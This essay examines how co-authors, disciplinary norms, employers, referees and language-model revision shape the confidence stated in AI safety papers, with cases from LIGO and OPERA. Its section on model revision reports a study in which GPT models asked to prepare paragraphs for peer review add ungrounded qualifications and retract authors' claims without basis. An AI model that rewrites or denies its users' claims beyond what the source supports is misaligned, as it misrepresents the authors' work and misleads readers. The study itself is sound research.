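# How co-authorship and consensus shape the confidence stated in AI safety research

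## What does it mean to say that a paper's confidence is negotiated?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Much of the work appears as safety proposals, which are papers or plans that set out a method or programme for making AI systems safe. A typical proposal has several authors, as is normal in computer science, the parent discipline. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) reports that solo authorship in computer science had fallen to 7% by the 2010s. Co-authors have to settle on one text, and readers will gather from it how likely the method is to work, even though the authors may well have disagreed about that.

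Here is an invented sentence of the kind that might close the introduction of a safety proposal:

> We believe this method is a promising route to overseeing systems more capable than us.

Suppose six researchers sign a paper that says "we" find a method promising. A reader will probably infer that all six examined the method and expect it to work, or at least rate it above the alternatives they know. The reader may also suppose that any of the six, asked alone, would give much the same answer. The wording doesn't support either inference. It gives no probability, no date and no test for deciding that the method has failed, and "we" is equally consistent with one researcher being convinced and the other five not objecting.

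### Words and beliefs

Stated confidence is how sure a text sounds to a reader that a claim is true or a proposal will work. Credence is the probability one person privately gives to a claim. In a paper with six authors, each author has their own credence, but all six share one text.

The information scientist Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, uses a related scheme with three parts: how far the evidence supports a claim, how strongly the publication words it, and how far other researchers accept it. Stated confidence corresponds to the strength of the wording, and the scheme does not include credence. Thelwall pictures scholars judging their evidence and then choosing how strongly to word their claims, presumably to win acceptance, so even a lone author's wording is partly aimed at an audience.

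A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". A booster, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates", strengthens it. Both are stance markers, the general name for wording that shows a writer's attitude to a claim. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) usefully separates the claim from these markers. It treats "smoking causes cancer" as a proposition, and whatever a writer adds about how well established it is as a separate layer. The paper cites earlier work showing that scientists who paraphrase a hedged claim often leave out the hedge.

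The invented sentence is harder to classify than it looks. For *Stance and engagement* (2005), the linguist Hyland studied 240 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed researchers in those fields. He gives a biologist's use of "promising" as an example of an attitude marker, a word that conveys a feeling or valuation rather than a degree of certainty. On that reading, "promising" in the invented sentence conveys no probability. "We believe" can express either caution or commitment. Hyland's *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) treats "I believe" as a hedge because it presents a claim as one person's opinion awaiting verification. But a philosopher whom Hyland interviewed valued the first person because it shows colleagues that the writer believes the claim.

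Counting the words that express doubt or certainty is not enough to determine how sure a text sounds. Hyland points out that expert readers may also notice when a writer declines to draw an obvious conclusion.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a group gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred claims and about seventy prove correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The invented sentence can't be scored this way.

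### Three things "promising" could express

The authors might be confident in a result, for example that people using the method in their experiment caught most of the errors planted in an AI system's work. They might be confident that the method will scale, meaning that it will still work on systems much more capable than the ones they tested. Or they might be confident that the work deserves money and attention.

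An author can sincerely hold a paper's different claims with very different levels of confidence. Suppose an author is 95% sure of the experimental result but gives the method only a 10% chance of scaling. If the next stage costs $2 million and success would be worth $100 million to the funder, the expected return is $10 million, five times the cost. The author can sincerely call the method promising on that basis, but a reader who takes the word as a forecast of success will greatly overestimate the author's confidence that the method will scale.

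NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist with each submission. Under the *Paper Checklist* (NeurIPS, 2026), claims should match the results and how far they can be expected to generalize. Authors may include aspirational goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not attain them. The conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) also offers a submission category for high-risk, high-reward ideas with preliminary results. An author submitting in that category can think an idea well worth publishing and still expect it to fail. The checklist deals well with confidence in a result, but it readily allows a phrase like "promising route", which names a goal without giving a probability of reaching it.

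### How a joint paper gets its words

Practice varies, but usually one or two lead authors write a draft in a shared document. Co-authors comment or edit directly, often on the parts they know best, and a senior author may rework the framing. Everyone then approves a version. Authors who work for a company may also need its clearance. The group posts the paper, submits it to a journal or conference, or does both, and revises it after referees respond.

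Much of this negotiation leaves no public trace, but Yang, Pei and Wu found a way to recover some of it. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which authors can define their own shortcuts, or macros. If an author had used a macro in an earlier paper, the researchers credited its reappearance to that author. Across 411,808 papers in which they could trace authors to particular sections, first authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results. Last authors, who in computer science are often the senior advisers, leaned toward introductions and discussions, where claims about the work's promise usually appear.

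The finding does not establish that senior authors write those sentences. The section-level figures show how each author divided their own effort, and first authors still contributed most overall. Macros are also better suited to equations than to prose. Yang and colleagues could check their estimates against actual editing histories for only two papers, and the correlation was moderate (r = 0.50, p = 0.07). Still, the finding raises the serious possibility that a sentence may be joint only in the sense that one person wrote it and the others let it stand.

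Formal authorship rules allow a paper to state a claim with more confidence than some of its authors have. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions for authorship in medical journals: a substantial contribution to the work, a part in drafting or critically reviewing the text, final approval of the published version, and agreement to be accountable for the work's accuracy and integrity. An author must also have confidence in the integrity of the co-authors' contributions. None of these conditions requires each author to be as confident in every claim as the text suggests, so an author can approve a sentence without fully believing it.

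Deadlines also affect the bargaining. NeurIPS doesn't allow authors to be added or removed after the abstract is due. A co-author who comes to dislike the wording after that date can press for a change, put up with it, or try to get the whole paper withdrawn, but can't just leave. The medical editors allow an author to leave after submission if all the authors sign a statement agreeing to it.

### The claim in three strengths

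"The confidence is negotiated" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

- Weak form: negotiation among co-authors affects the wording.
- Middle form: the joint wording often matches no author's credence.
- Strong form: the wording tells us almost nothing about what the authors believe.

The weak form of the claim is only that discussion among co-authors sometimes changes a sentence. Anyone who has written with colleagues will find that easy to accept. The wording can still closely match what the co-authors believe, since the discussion may have corrected one author's exaggeration.

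The middle form requires a definition of a match. Suppose typical readers take the invented sentence to mean a 55% chance of success, while the three authors privately put the chance at 20%, 40% and 70%. If a match means being within ten percentage points, the sentence matches no author's view. But if more pessimistic teams reliably wrote sentences that readers took to mean 30%, readers could still learn a good deal about a team from its prose, and the strong form would be false.

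The strong form of the claim is that, across many papers, knowing how confident a text sounds would barely improve a guess about how confident its authors are. This could be true for reasons unrelated to co-authorship. If every writer in a field called every method promising, the word would carry no information even in solo papers. Showing that wording is uninformative would therefore not be enough to show that negotiation is the cause.

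### Other explanations for the same sentence

The simplest alternative explanation is that all six authors think the method is promising, mean roughly the same thing by that, and wrote it down. Such agreement would not be surprising, since people who share an outlook tend to work together.

Genre also affects how much confidence a paper states. Scientific readers expect new claims to be hedged. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) quotes the linguist Greg Myers, who remarks that a claim without a hedge is probably not new knowledge. Watson and Crick introduced the structure of DNA in 1953 with "We wish to suggest". Choi and colleagues ask whether the pair really meant to be modest, which we can't tell from the wording. Hyland gives three reasons to hedge: to be precise about the state of knowledge, to protect oneself against being wrong,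 and to show respect to readers who will judge the claim. He adds that one often can't tell which reason lies behind a given hedge. He writes that in his own article he had to "temper personal conviction with community practice".

Writers also have an incentive to promote their work. A sociologist told Hyland that when people use words like "suggest", "no one knows their work". Another described building a façade of authority, saying "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". Here the writer chose the gap between wording and belief, without a co-author's involvement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring exaggeration in scientific papers, found that claims that went further beyond their evidence contained more words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely", and slightly fewer such as "show" and "demonstrate". The invented sentence contains none of these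 words, so if it oversells, it does so less obviously.

Employers can also alter a paper's text. In 2020 Google introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics" and in at least three cases asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reports that a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation, but said they need not hide from real challenges. According to a passage of the Reuters story that Hasnain reposted, a draft of that study listed concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization, which were replaced in the published version. This is direct evidence that a company's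 review can change how a paper sounds, but it concerns the company's own products rather than a safety proposal, and three cases cannot show how common the practice was.

More recent reports are about whether work is published at all. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times account of stricter vetting of papers at Google DeepMind. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If the discouraging papers are the ones that stay unpublished, which neither report establishes, such restrictions could make the literature sound more confident without anyone editing a sentence.

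Editors and referees usually push authors toward caution. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to check whether claims are well supported, and a biologist told Hyland that colleagues advise against committing firmly to a position because the paper might not get published. Authors who expect this pressure may soften a sentence before any referee sees it.

### What would tell them apart

These explanations can all be partly true of the same paper. They do lead one to expect different things, though.

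| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | The sentence changes after a co-author objects, and the authors' private credences do not change with it |
| Real belief | Authors asked separately give similar credences, and surer teams write surer sentences |
| Genre | Authors with very different credences use the same phrases, in solo papers as well as joint ones |
| Incentive to promote | The same authors sound surer where attention or money is at stake than in their private notes |
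| Employer review | The wording shifts after company clearance, or researchers word similar claims differently once they leave |
| Editors and referees | The submitted and accepted versions differ at the points the reviews raised |

Solo papers are the easiest comparison, since a lone author has no co-authors to bargain with, but people who write alone may choose different topics or hold stronger opinions. Comparing parts of one paper keeps the list of authors constant. Thelwall, using a language model as the judge, found the main claim weaker in the discussion than in the abstract or conclusion in most of the journals studied. A single shared belief is unlikely to explain that difference by itself, but different authors may have written the different parts.

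The best test would follow a paper from the start. Before drafting began, researchers would ask each author for separate credences about the result, scaling and the value of the work. They would keep every version and comment, have outside readers judge the final text, and then ask the authors again. The second round of questions is essential because co-authors may change one another's minds. If a sceptical co-author talked the others down from 70% to 40% and the text softened accordingly, the negotiated wording would still report what they now believe.

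Editing histories make it possible to compare a paper's successive drafts, but the work is laborious. In the two histories that Yang and colleagues counted by hand, the most active contributor had made 533 edits. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI safety papers. Even a complete set of drafts would show only that the wording had changed, unless there was also a record of how confident each author privately was.

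## Can a text's confidence be measured, and what affects it?

Comparing what co-authors believe with what they publish requires measuring how confident the published text sounds. The traditional method is to count hedges, which is quick enough to cover thousands of papers. Newer studies ask readers to judge whole sentences, or train a language model to imitate those readers. Neither approach measures how confident the authors actually are, but both have shown that stated confidence varies with the discipline, the decade, the section of the paper and, recently, the instructions authors give to AI systems.

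### What hedge counts pick up

In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 per paper. Marketing had 20.0 and philosophy 18.5, while physics had 9.6 and electrical engineering, the closest of the eight to computer science, had 8.2. Hyland's explanation is that physicists and engineers often write for readers who share their methods and know the earlier work, so they can take more for granted. Writers in the softer fields can assume less about what readers will accept, so they word their own claims more cautiously. The gap is unlikely to mean that philosophers doubt their claims about twice as much as physicists do.

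The type of text also affects how confident it sounds. Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Part of the difference reflects real certainty, since textbooks mostly present settled knowledge. But textbook authors also have less reason to be deferential, because they have no expert readers to win over.

Hyland's three purposes for hedging (precision, self-protection and respect for readers) explain why a hedge is not a direct report of doubt. "X may cause Y" does express doubt when it is the most accurate summary of the evidence. "It appears that X causes Y" leaves the writer out of the sentence, which limits the damage to their reputation if the claim fails. "We suggest that X causes Y" presents the claim as one view for colleagues to judge. An author could write any of these sentences whether they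 were 60% or 95% sure.

Scientists also tend to attribute their judgements to their results, as in "the data suggest". A biologist told Hyland that researchers would "prefer to say the relationship lies in the data than our heads". When a paper has six authors, such a sentence doesn't commit them to a shared belief.

### What readers perceive

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) checked hedge counts against readers' impressions. They collected 2,167 findings from scientific abstracts and news stories about research. Trained annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain the findings sounded, and they agreed fairly well for a subjective task (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

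Findings with more hedges did sound less certain, but the correlation was only 0.55 in magnitude, so hedge counts accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the ratings. For example, one finding that only called for more work on whether a link was causal had no word from the hedge list in it, yet it scored 1.5 out of 6 for certainty. A sentence recommending a way to characterize liquid-repellent surfaces scored 4.0 even though it contained four listed words, including "should" and "apparent", which was part of a technical term.

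Even 0.55 may overstate how well the method works, because Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge, more than in ordinary scientific prose. A simple statistical model given only the frequencies of hedge words made useless predictions (r = -0.02) on findings it had not seen, which included a random sample. A similar model that used all the words and short phrases reached 0.55, and a neural language model trained on scientific text averaged 0.63.

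The annotators also marked which parts of a finding sounded certain or uncertain, using six aspects. The examples here are invented.

| Aspect | What it concerns | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A specific quantity | "The monitor caught roughly 80 errors" |
| Extent | A proportion, or the size of a change | "Errors fell moderately" |
| Probability | Whether something happens, or whether two things are linked | "The monitor may catch deception" |
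| Condition | Something the result depends on | "It could work if the monitor can be made reliable" |
| Framing | The authors' own interpretation | "We suspect the monitor reduced errors" |
| Suggestion | What anyone should do next | "Developers probably need a monitor" |

Uncertainty about probability or a suggestion sharply lowered the overall confidence rating, while uncertainty about a number or an extent hardly affected it. A simple count of hedging words treats "roughly" and "may" as equal, although readers do not. Readers also differ in the probability they attach to words like "likely", so an average rating hides some disagreement.

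The scheme only partly fits safety proposals, because the annotators rated findings. It could apply to a sentence about how many errors a method caught. But "We believe this method is a promising route", though it contains framing, is mainly a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

### Larger teams, surer abstracts

Pei and Jurgens then used their best model to rate 265,758 findings from 55,178 abstracts. They asked whether the ratings varied with the number of authors and with the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. They controlled for the research field, the standing of the authors and their institutions, and the finding's length and readability.

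Findings from larger teams sounded slightly more certain. On the six-point scale, findings from papers with 21 to 30 authors were rated about 0.19 points higher than those from single-author papers, and papers with six authors already showed about two thirds of that increase. Above 30 authors, the ratings dipped slightly. The differences between fields were larger. For example, the estimated rating for surgery was about half a point higher than for computer science.

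Larger teams tend to sound more confident, though one might expect them to sound more cautious if co-authors generally worked under a veto rule, in which a sentence stands only if no author objects. The correlation does not refute the idea that they do, because larger teams differ from smaller ones in many respects. Pei and Jurgens suggest several explanations. More people can check a result, and a large team can run a bigger experiment, so its findings may deserve more confidence. Small teams more often pursue new ideas, which are uncertain, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Alternatively, many authors on a large team may be too far from the experiment to describe its weaknesses precisely. Under the first two explanations, the more confident wording could reflect real belief. Under the third, the text might sound more confident than it would if the people who ran the experiment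 wrote it alone.

The pattern disappeared in news stories, where certainty stayed fairly steady across team sizes. Journalists may ignore differences in the strength of results, or the differences may lie more in the authors' wording than in the results, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Journal prestige had a less regular effect. Findings in the lowest-impact journals sounded the most certain, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that stricter review at better journals leads to more exact wording. However, findings in journals with impact factors of 21 to 30 scored about as high for certainty as those in journals with an impact factor of 1.

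These findings are correlational and cover only abstracts. The papers are also an unusual group because they had attracted coverage from American news outlets. The model's ratings correlated at 0.70 with human ratings. Random errors largely cancel out over a quarter of a million findings, but a systematic error would remain. For instance, if the model tended to rate the vocabulary of large clinical trials as certain, team size would appear to matter more than it does.

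The study covers AI only briefly and does not treat AI safety separately. With the other factors held constant, findings in computer science and artificial intelligence scored slightly below average for certainty (estimates of -0.21 and -0.25), while the estimate for machine learning was close to zero. These figures describe reported findings that reached the news, and they don't measure how confidently safety researchers write about methods they hope will work.

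### Fewer hedges over time

In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) counted hedges in the full texts of articles that *Science* published between 1997 and 2021. Thelwall puts the number of articles at 2,652. The frequency of the about 50 terms they counted fell from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, a drop of about 42%. These figures come from *Science*'s news report on the study, as quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*.

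Yao and colleagues propose that authors leave out hedges to promote their research. They cite a correlation between the decline in hedging and the increasingly positive language of academic writing. That is weak evidence, because two trends that both run steadily for 25 years will correlate even if they are unrelated. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (2025) does at least suggest a plausible incentive. Its examples of promotional words include "promising", which a reader could take as modest.

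A falling hedge count can't establish that scientists now claim absolute certainty, since writers may be dropping boosters as well. The blog Behind the Black drew that conclusion from the decline, saying that scientists do so "without hesitation or even proof". Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted both hedges and boosters in 240 articles from four disciplines. They read every match in context, so that "could" did not count as a hedge where it meant "was able to". They found the following rates per 10,000 words:

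| Discipline | Hedges, 1960 | Hedges, 2020 | Boosters, 1960 | Boosters, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 143.8 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 43.9 |
| History | 132.6 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 92.9 |
| Physics | 117.9 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 84.0 |

Hedges fell by 36% to 40% in every discipline. In education and history, boosters fell by about as much, so the balance between the two barely changed and authors commented less on how sure they were. In physics and mechanical engineering, boosters hardly fell. They were less common than hedges in 1960 but more common by 2020. Yang and Guo interpret the overall decline as a move towards an objective, data-based style, but the figures for physics and engineering are also compatible with bolder writing.

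Not all studies agree with this picture. Yang and Guo cite work that found fewer hedges and more boosters in biochemistry articles between 1972 and 2017, and a comparison of articles from 1965 to 2015 that found hedges becoming more common in the hard sciences. They attribute the conflicts to differences in the disciplines and article sections examined. In any case, readers can't treat a difference in hedging between a 2026 safety paper and a 1990 scientific paper as a difference in belief.

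### Abstracts and discussions

Pei and Jurgens rated only abstracts, which may not be typical of the papers they introduce. Thelwall compared abstracts with discussion and conclusion sections in eight journals from the publisher MDPI, on subjects from agronomy to the humanities. Thelwall gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI language model, which identified the main result and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in each of the three sections. Excluding articles without a complete set of scores left 14,149.

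Discussions made weaker claims than abstracts and conclusions only in the six journals covering agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability. In those journals, the strongest claims were sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in all three sections. Overall, claims were strongest in the more formal subjects and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Hedges were nearly universal in most of the journals but less common in the mathematics and electronics ones, possibly because proofs leave little to hedge.

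Thelwall wanted to learn how a language model would interpret the claims, since people increasingly get research findings through such models, and did not check the scores against human readers. The results are therefore provisional as a measure of what human readers perceive. The model also scored all three sections in a single answer, so what it had learned about how abstracts usually sound may have influenced the scores. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a safety proposal's confidence from its abstract alone, particularly as electronics, the journal subject closest to computer science, followed the same pattern.

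### When a language model revises the paper

It is no longer safe to assume that a paper's wording comes from people. A study in *Science Advances* estimated that authors had used language models to process at least 13.5% of one year's abstracts, or about 200,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts*.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, examined how authors' claims change when language models revise their writing. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and had 12 models revise them, including eight successive versions of OpenAI's GPT. Each prompt contained one paragraph, the part of the paper it came from, and an instruction to make the paragraph hold up under peer review.

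Liao and colleagues compared each qualification with the material the model was given, to separate ordinary caution from what they call defensive writing. If the original paragraph mentions that a method failed on long documents, repeating this is ordinary caution. A qualification counts as ungrounded if the source gives no basis for it. For example, the model might state that the results do not establish some conclusion, raise a doubt absent from the source, or restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Another language model classified the qualifications without knowing who had written the text. In a test with planted sentences, it caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

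In paragraphs analysing results, the human authors wrote 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.47 in GPT-5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Across all paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, meaning its revision explicitly denied the claim as originally written. No other model retracted more than 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and added almost no ungrounded qualifications.

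The number of qualifications in a model's revision depended heavily on the instruction. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models used more qualifications than the authors had. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They also added many when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review, but far fewer when asked to maximize the chance of acceptance. The effect grew when a model first wrote its own review and then revised the paragraph in response. After one such round, three GPT versions had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that their network had "better stability properties", and the model revised the paragraph to say explicitly that they were not claiming this.

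Some of the retreat from the papers' claims was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and assessed GPT-6 Astra's changes to 58 claims, most of which the coding model had marked as retracted. Both students thought 20 of the claims were overstated or contradicted by the paper, and they agreed that the change was warranted in every case. Both thought four others were well supported, and they judged those changes unnecessary. Added qualifications were warranted less often. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

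The qualifications, redundant or not, can raise review scores. Two language models acting as reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs revised with a reviewer's concerns in mind than to paragraphs that the same writer had only polished. When Liao and colleagues had the qualifications removed, the overall score fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale, although part of the drop may reflect other content that was lost. Four doctoral students, however, found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read, and their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5.

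That last comparison suggests that wording does not always reveal belief. Both versions came from the same paragraphs, which the authors had finished writing years earlier, so their credences could not have changed. Readers still perceived them as clearly less certain in one version because someone had given the model a different instruction. With only four readers, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also left out an important step, since real authors can restore a claim that a model has weakened. But an author who is short of time may let the new wording stand, especially if it looks safer. Acceptance, which means agreeing to treat a claim as the group's position whether or not one believes it, can then extend to a sentence that none of the authors wrote.

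If a team overrates its method and a model corrects the overstatement, the revised paper may also fit the evidence better but give readers a less accurate impression of how optimistic the team is. If many teams ask the same model to prepare their papers for review, the papers could become similarly cautious even where the teams' credences differ widely. To infer the authors' beliefs from such a paper, a reader would need to know which model they used, what they asked it to do and which of its changes they reversed.

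## Do co-authors believe what their joint paper says, and must they?

A paper's wording does not reveal what its authors believe, but someone can ask them. For *The hidden research paper* (2002), Richard Horton sent six questions to all 54 people listed as contributors to ten research articles in *The Lancet*, the medical journal he edited. The questions covered each study's key findings, strengths, weaknesses, fit with other evidence, implications, and what research should come next, according to his preliminary report in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts*. Thirty-six contributors (67%) replied. Horton compared each person's answers with those of their colleagues and with the printed article.

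Horton found that contributors often admitted important weaknesses that the article did not mention. They also frequently disagreed about how much their findings mattered, what they implied and where research should go next, and the articles commonly left out that disagreement. Horton concluded that a research paper "rarely represents the opinions of those scientists whose work it reports", and wrote of "(self-)censored criticism".

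"Rarely" is too strong a claim to base on ten papers. Horton chose them deliberately, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate a rate even for *The Lancet*. A third of the contributors did not answer. Horton did the qualitative analysis himself, so it depends on his judgement alone of when an answer and an article differ.

Horton's survey is good evidence that articles leave out reservations their authors hold, but it can't establish that writing together is the reason. Someone asked to name a study's weaknesses will usually come up with a few, and a sole author might well do the same. Every paper in the sample had at least two contributors, so Horton had no solo papers for comparison. Horton also didn't collect probabilities, and two contributors could disagree sharply about the importance of a drug trial while both being 95% sure that the drug worked.

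In the preliminary report, which had complete data for only five of the groups, Horton also wrote that contributors who had done less of the writing were more critical of the study's design, and that their criticisms did not appear in the article. This would be evidence of whose doubts are left out during drafting, but the claim is not repeated in the abstract of the 2002 paper.

Some authors may have little opinion to suppress. At the same Peer Review Congress, Mowatt and Grimshaw reported on 362 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. For 9% of them, the main contact said that not every author would feel comfortable presenting the major conclusions in a talk. In Laine and colleagues' study of 206 papers in two medical journals, 93% of first authors reported approving the manuscript, but only 70% of third authors did. Part of that gap may come from authors forgetting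 to mention their approval. In a Dutch journal that let authors describe their contributions freely, only 6 of 310 mentioned approving the final version, although most had apparently read it.

### Papers and conversation

In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay argued against the kind of reading that treats the article as the official version and the answers to Horton as the truth. They interviewed biochemists who disagreed about how cells store energy, and compared the interviews with the same scientists' papers. In the papers, conclusions seemed to follow impersonally from the data, while in the interviews the biochemists talked about hunches, loyalties, rivalries and who was skilled at laboratory work. They also tended to use the two styles selectively, attributing their own views to the evidence and their opponents' mistakes to personality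 or prejudice.

Gilbert and Mulkay thought scientists fit their accounts to the occasion both in interviews and in print, rather than telling the truth in interviews and concealing it in print. The replies to Horton were also written for an occasion, an inquiry from a journal editor about weaknesses. A private answer may still be closer to a person's credence than a joint article, since no colleague has to approve it, but it isn't a direct measurement of that credence.

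### A poll on the word "direct"

Records made while a group is writing avoid some of these problems. The sociologist Harry Collins had access to the email lists and teleconferences of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves that involved more than 1,000 scientists, according to Foust's review of Collins's book *Gravity's Kiss*. LIGO's two observatories first detected a wave on 14 September 2015. *On the "Direct Detection" of Gravitational Waves* (Elder, 2023) draws on the book to describe how the LIGO-Virgo collaboration argued over what to call the detection.

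Hulse, Taylor and Weisberg had already given astronomers convincing evidence of gravitational waves by studying a pair of stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate theory predicted. Calling the new result the first "direct detection" would set it apart from that work. One member wanted to keep the phrase out of the title, abstract and introduction because some astronomers thought it belittled the earlier work. Other members thought leaving it out would be absurdly modest. LIGO had promised a "direct detection" in its mission statement, and one member had surveyed popular science articles and concluded that the public would also see the result as one.

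Scientists also disagreed about whether the word meant anything. One called it a red herring because both teams had watched masses move under the influence of gravitational waves, whether those masses were mirrors or neutron stars. This scientist was impressed instead that LIGO had built its own receiver and knew exactly how it worked.

Those in charge of the paper settled the matter by polling the whole collaboration. Members preferred a title without "direct" but thought the word was OK in the body, and the published text followed the poll. Elder points out that the result doesn't show why people voted as they did. A member could have found the distinction sound, wanted a title that spared colleagues' feelings, or just wanted to get the paper out.

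The LIGO record therefore supports the weak form of the claim about negotiation, that discussion among co-authors affects the wording. It gives less support to the middle form, that the wording matches no author's credence, because the co-authors argued about how to describe the detection, not whether it had happened. The poll measured acceptance, and a person can agree that a word is OK to print while thinking it a red herring. Readers of the finished paper cannot tell that some of the group thought so.

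### The physicists who would not sign

Members of the OPERA collaboration disagreed about the result itself. In September 2011 this group of about 160 physicists announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy 60.7 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that before the announcement, after heated discussions, a majority voted for a plan by the group's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, to post a preprint and give seminars first, and submit to a journal later. Each member could then decide whether to sign, and about ten senior people did not. *Faster-than-light neutrino result to get extra checks*, another news report from the time, puts the number at fifteen.

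One refusal was directly about stated confidence. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, said: "I didn't sign because I thought the estimated error was not correct." He thought it was larger than the stated 10 nanoseconds. The arithmetic shows how much depended on this. OPERA estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error, from possible faults in the equipment and analysis, of 7.4. If the two are independent, they combine as follows:

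√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

The measured early arrival of 60.7 nanoseconds is six times the stated error, which the collaboration reported as "6σ", or about a one in a billion chance of a fluke. If the true error were 20 nanoseconds (an invented figure), the same measurement would be only about 3σ, or roughly a one in 700 chance. So Stanco could accept all of his colleagues' timing measurements and still reject their stated confidence in the result.

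Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and also did not sign, was more worried about errors nobody had thought of. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she told Physics World, and she wanted the group to check them before submitting to a journal. Laura Patrizii of the Bologna group signed but sympathized with those who didn't. She said that nobody suspected a hidden mistake, but that some would feel more at ease with independent checks.

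After a further test with shorter pulses of neutrinos, OPERA produced a new version of its paper in November. Ereditato said of its authors, "They all signed", according to The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*. An OPERA member told the physics blog Science 2.0 that four people who had refused to sign in September now signed, and four who had signed in September dropped out. Gizmodo counted 174 names on the first version and 179 on the second. These accounts conflict, and the totals alone don't show how many people joined and how many left.

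The neutrinos had not travelled faster than light. A faulty cable and a timing flaw in the experiment's master clock had skewed the measurements, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*. Cold Facts' *OPERA leaders step down* (2012) reports that group leaders had voted 16 to 13 against the experiment's two leaders, with several abstaining. One of the complaints was that the original announcement should have presented the result more clearly as preliminary.

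The people who signed may have been sincere, even though the result was wrong. But signing was a yes-or-no choice, so people with quite different levels of confidence could all sign. The refusals are more informative because Stanco and Hagner each gave a reason. An ordinary reader of the preprint would not have learned about these refusals, because an author list does not show who declined to sign.

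### Publishing without belief

Stanco evidently thought that signing would commit him to the error estimate. Philosophers have argued since 2019 over whether authors in general must believe what they publish. Much of the argument depends on the difference between belief and acceptance. On a common view, belief responds to evidence and people can't choose it, so Stanco could not have decided to believe the 10-nanosecond estimate just because the collaboration needed him to. Acceptance is usually voluntary, so he could have decided to let the figure stand as the group's.

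Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022), defends publishing claims one doesn't believe, but limits the argument to philosophy. Plakias starts by arguing that a rule requiring belief would favour arrogant authors. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything, which may lead a modest author, but not an arrogant one, to doubt their own conclusion.

The next premise is that readers don't need the author to believe the paper, because they can judge the evidence it presents. Referees in philosophy commonly assess papers without knowing who wrote them. If a referee recommended a paper and then learned that its author had just published the opposite view, Plakias thinks the referee should be surprised but should not change the verdict. Plakias condemns hoaxes and careless work under rules that don't require belief. A hoaxer isn't doing research at all, and someone who writes an encyclopedia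 entry without reading the literature has been negligent, whatever they believe.

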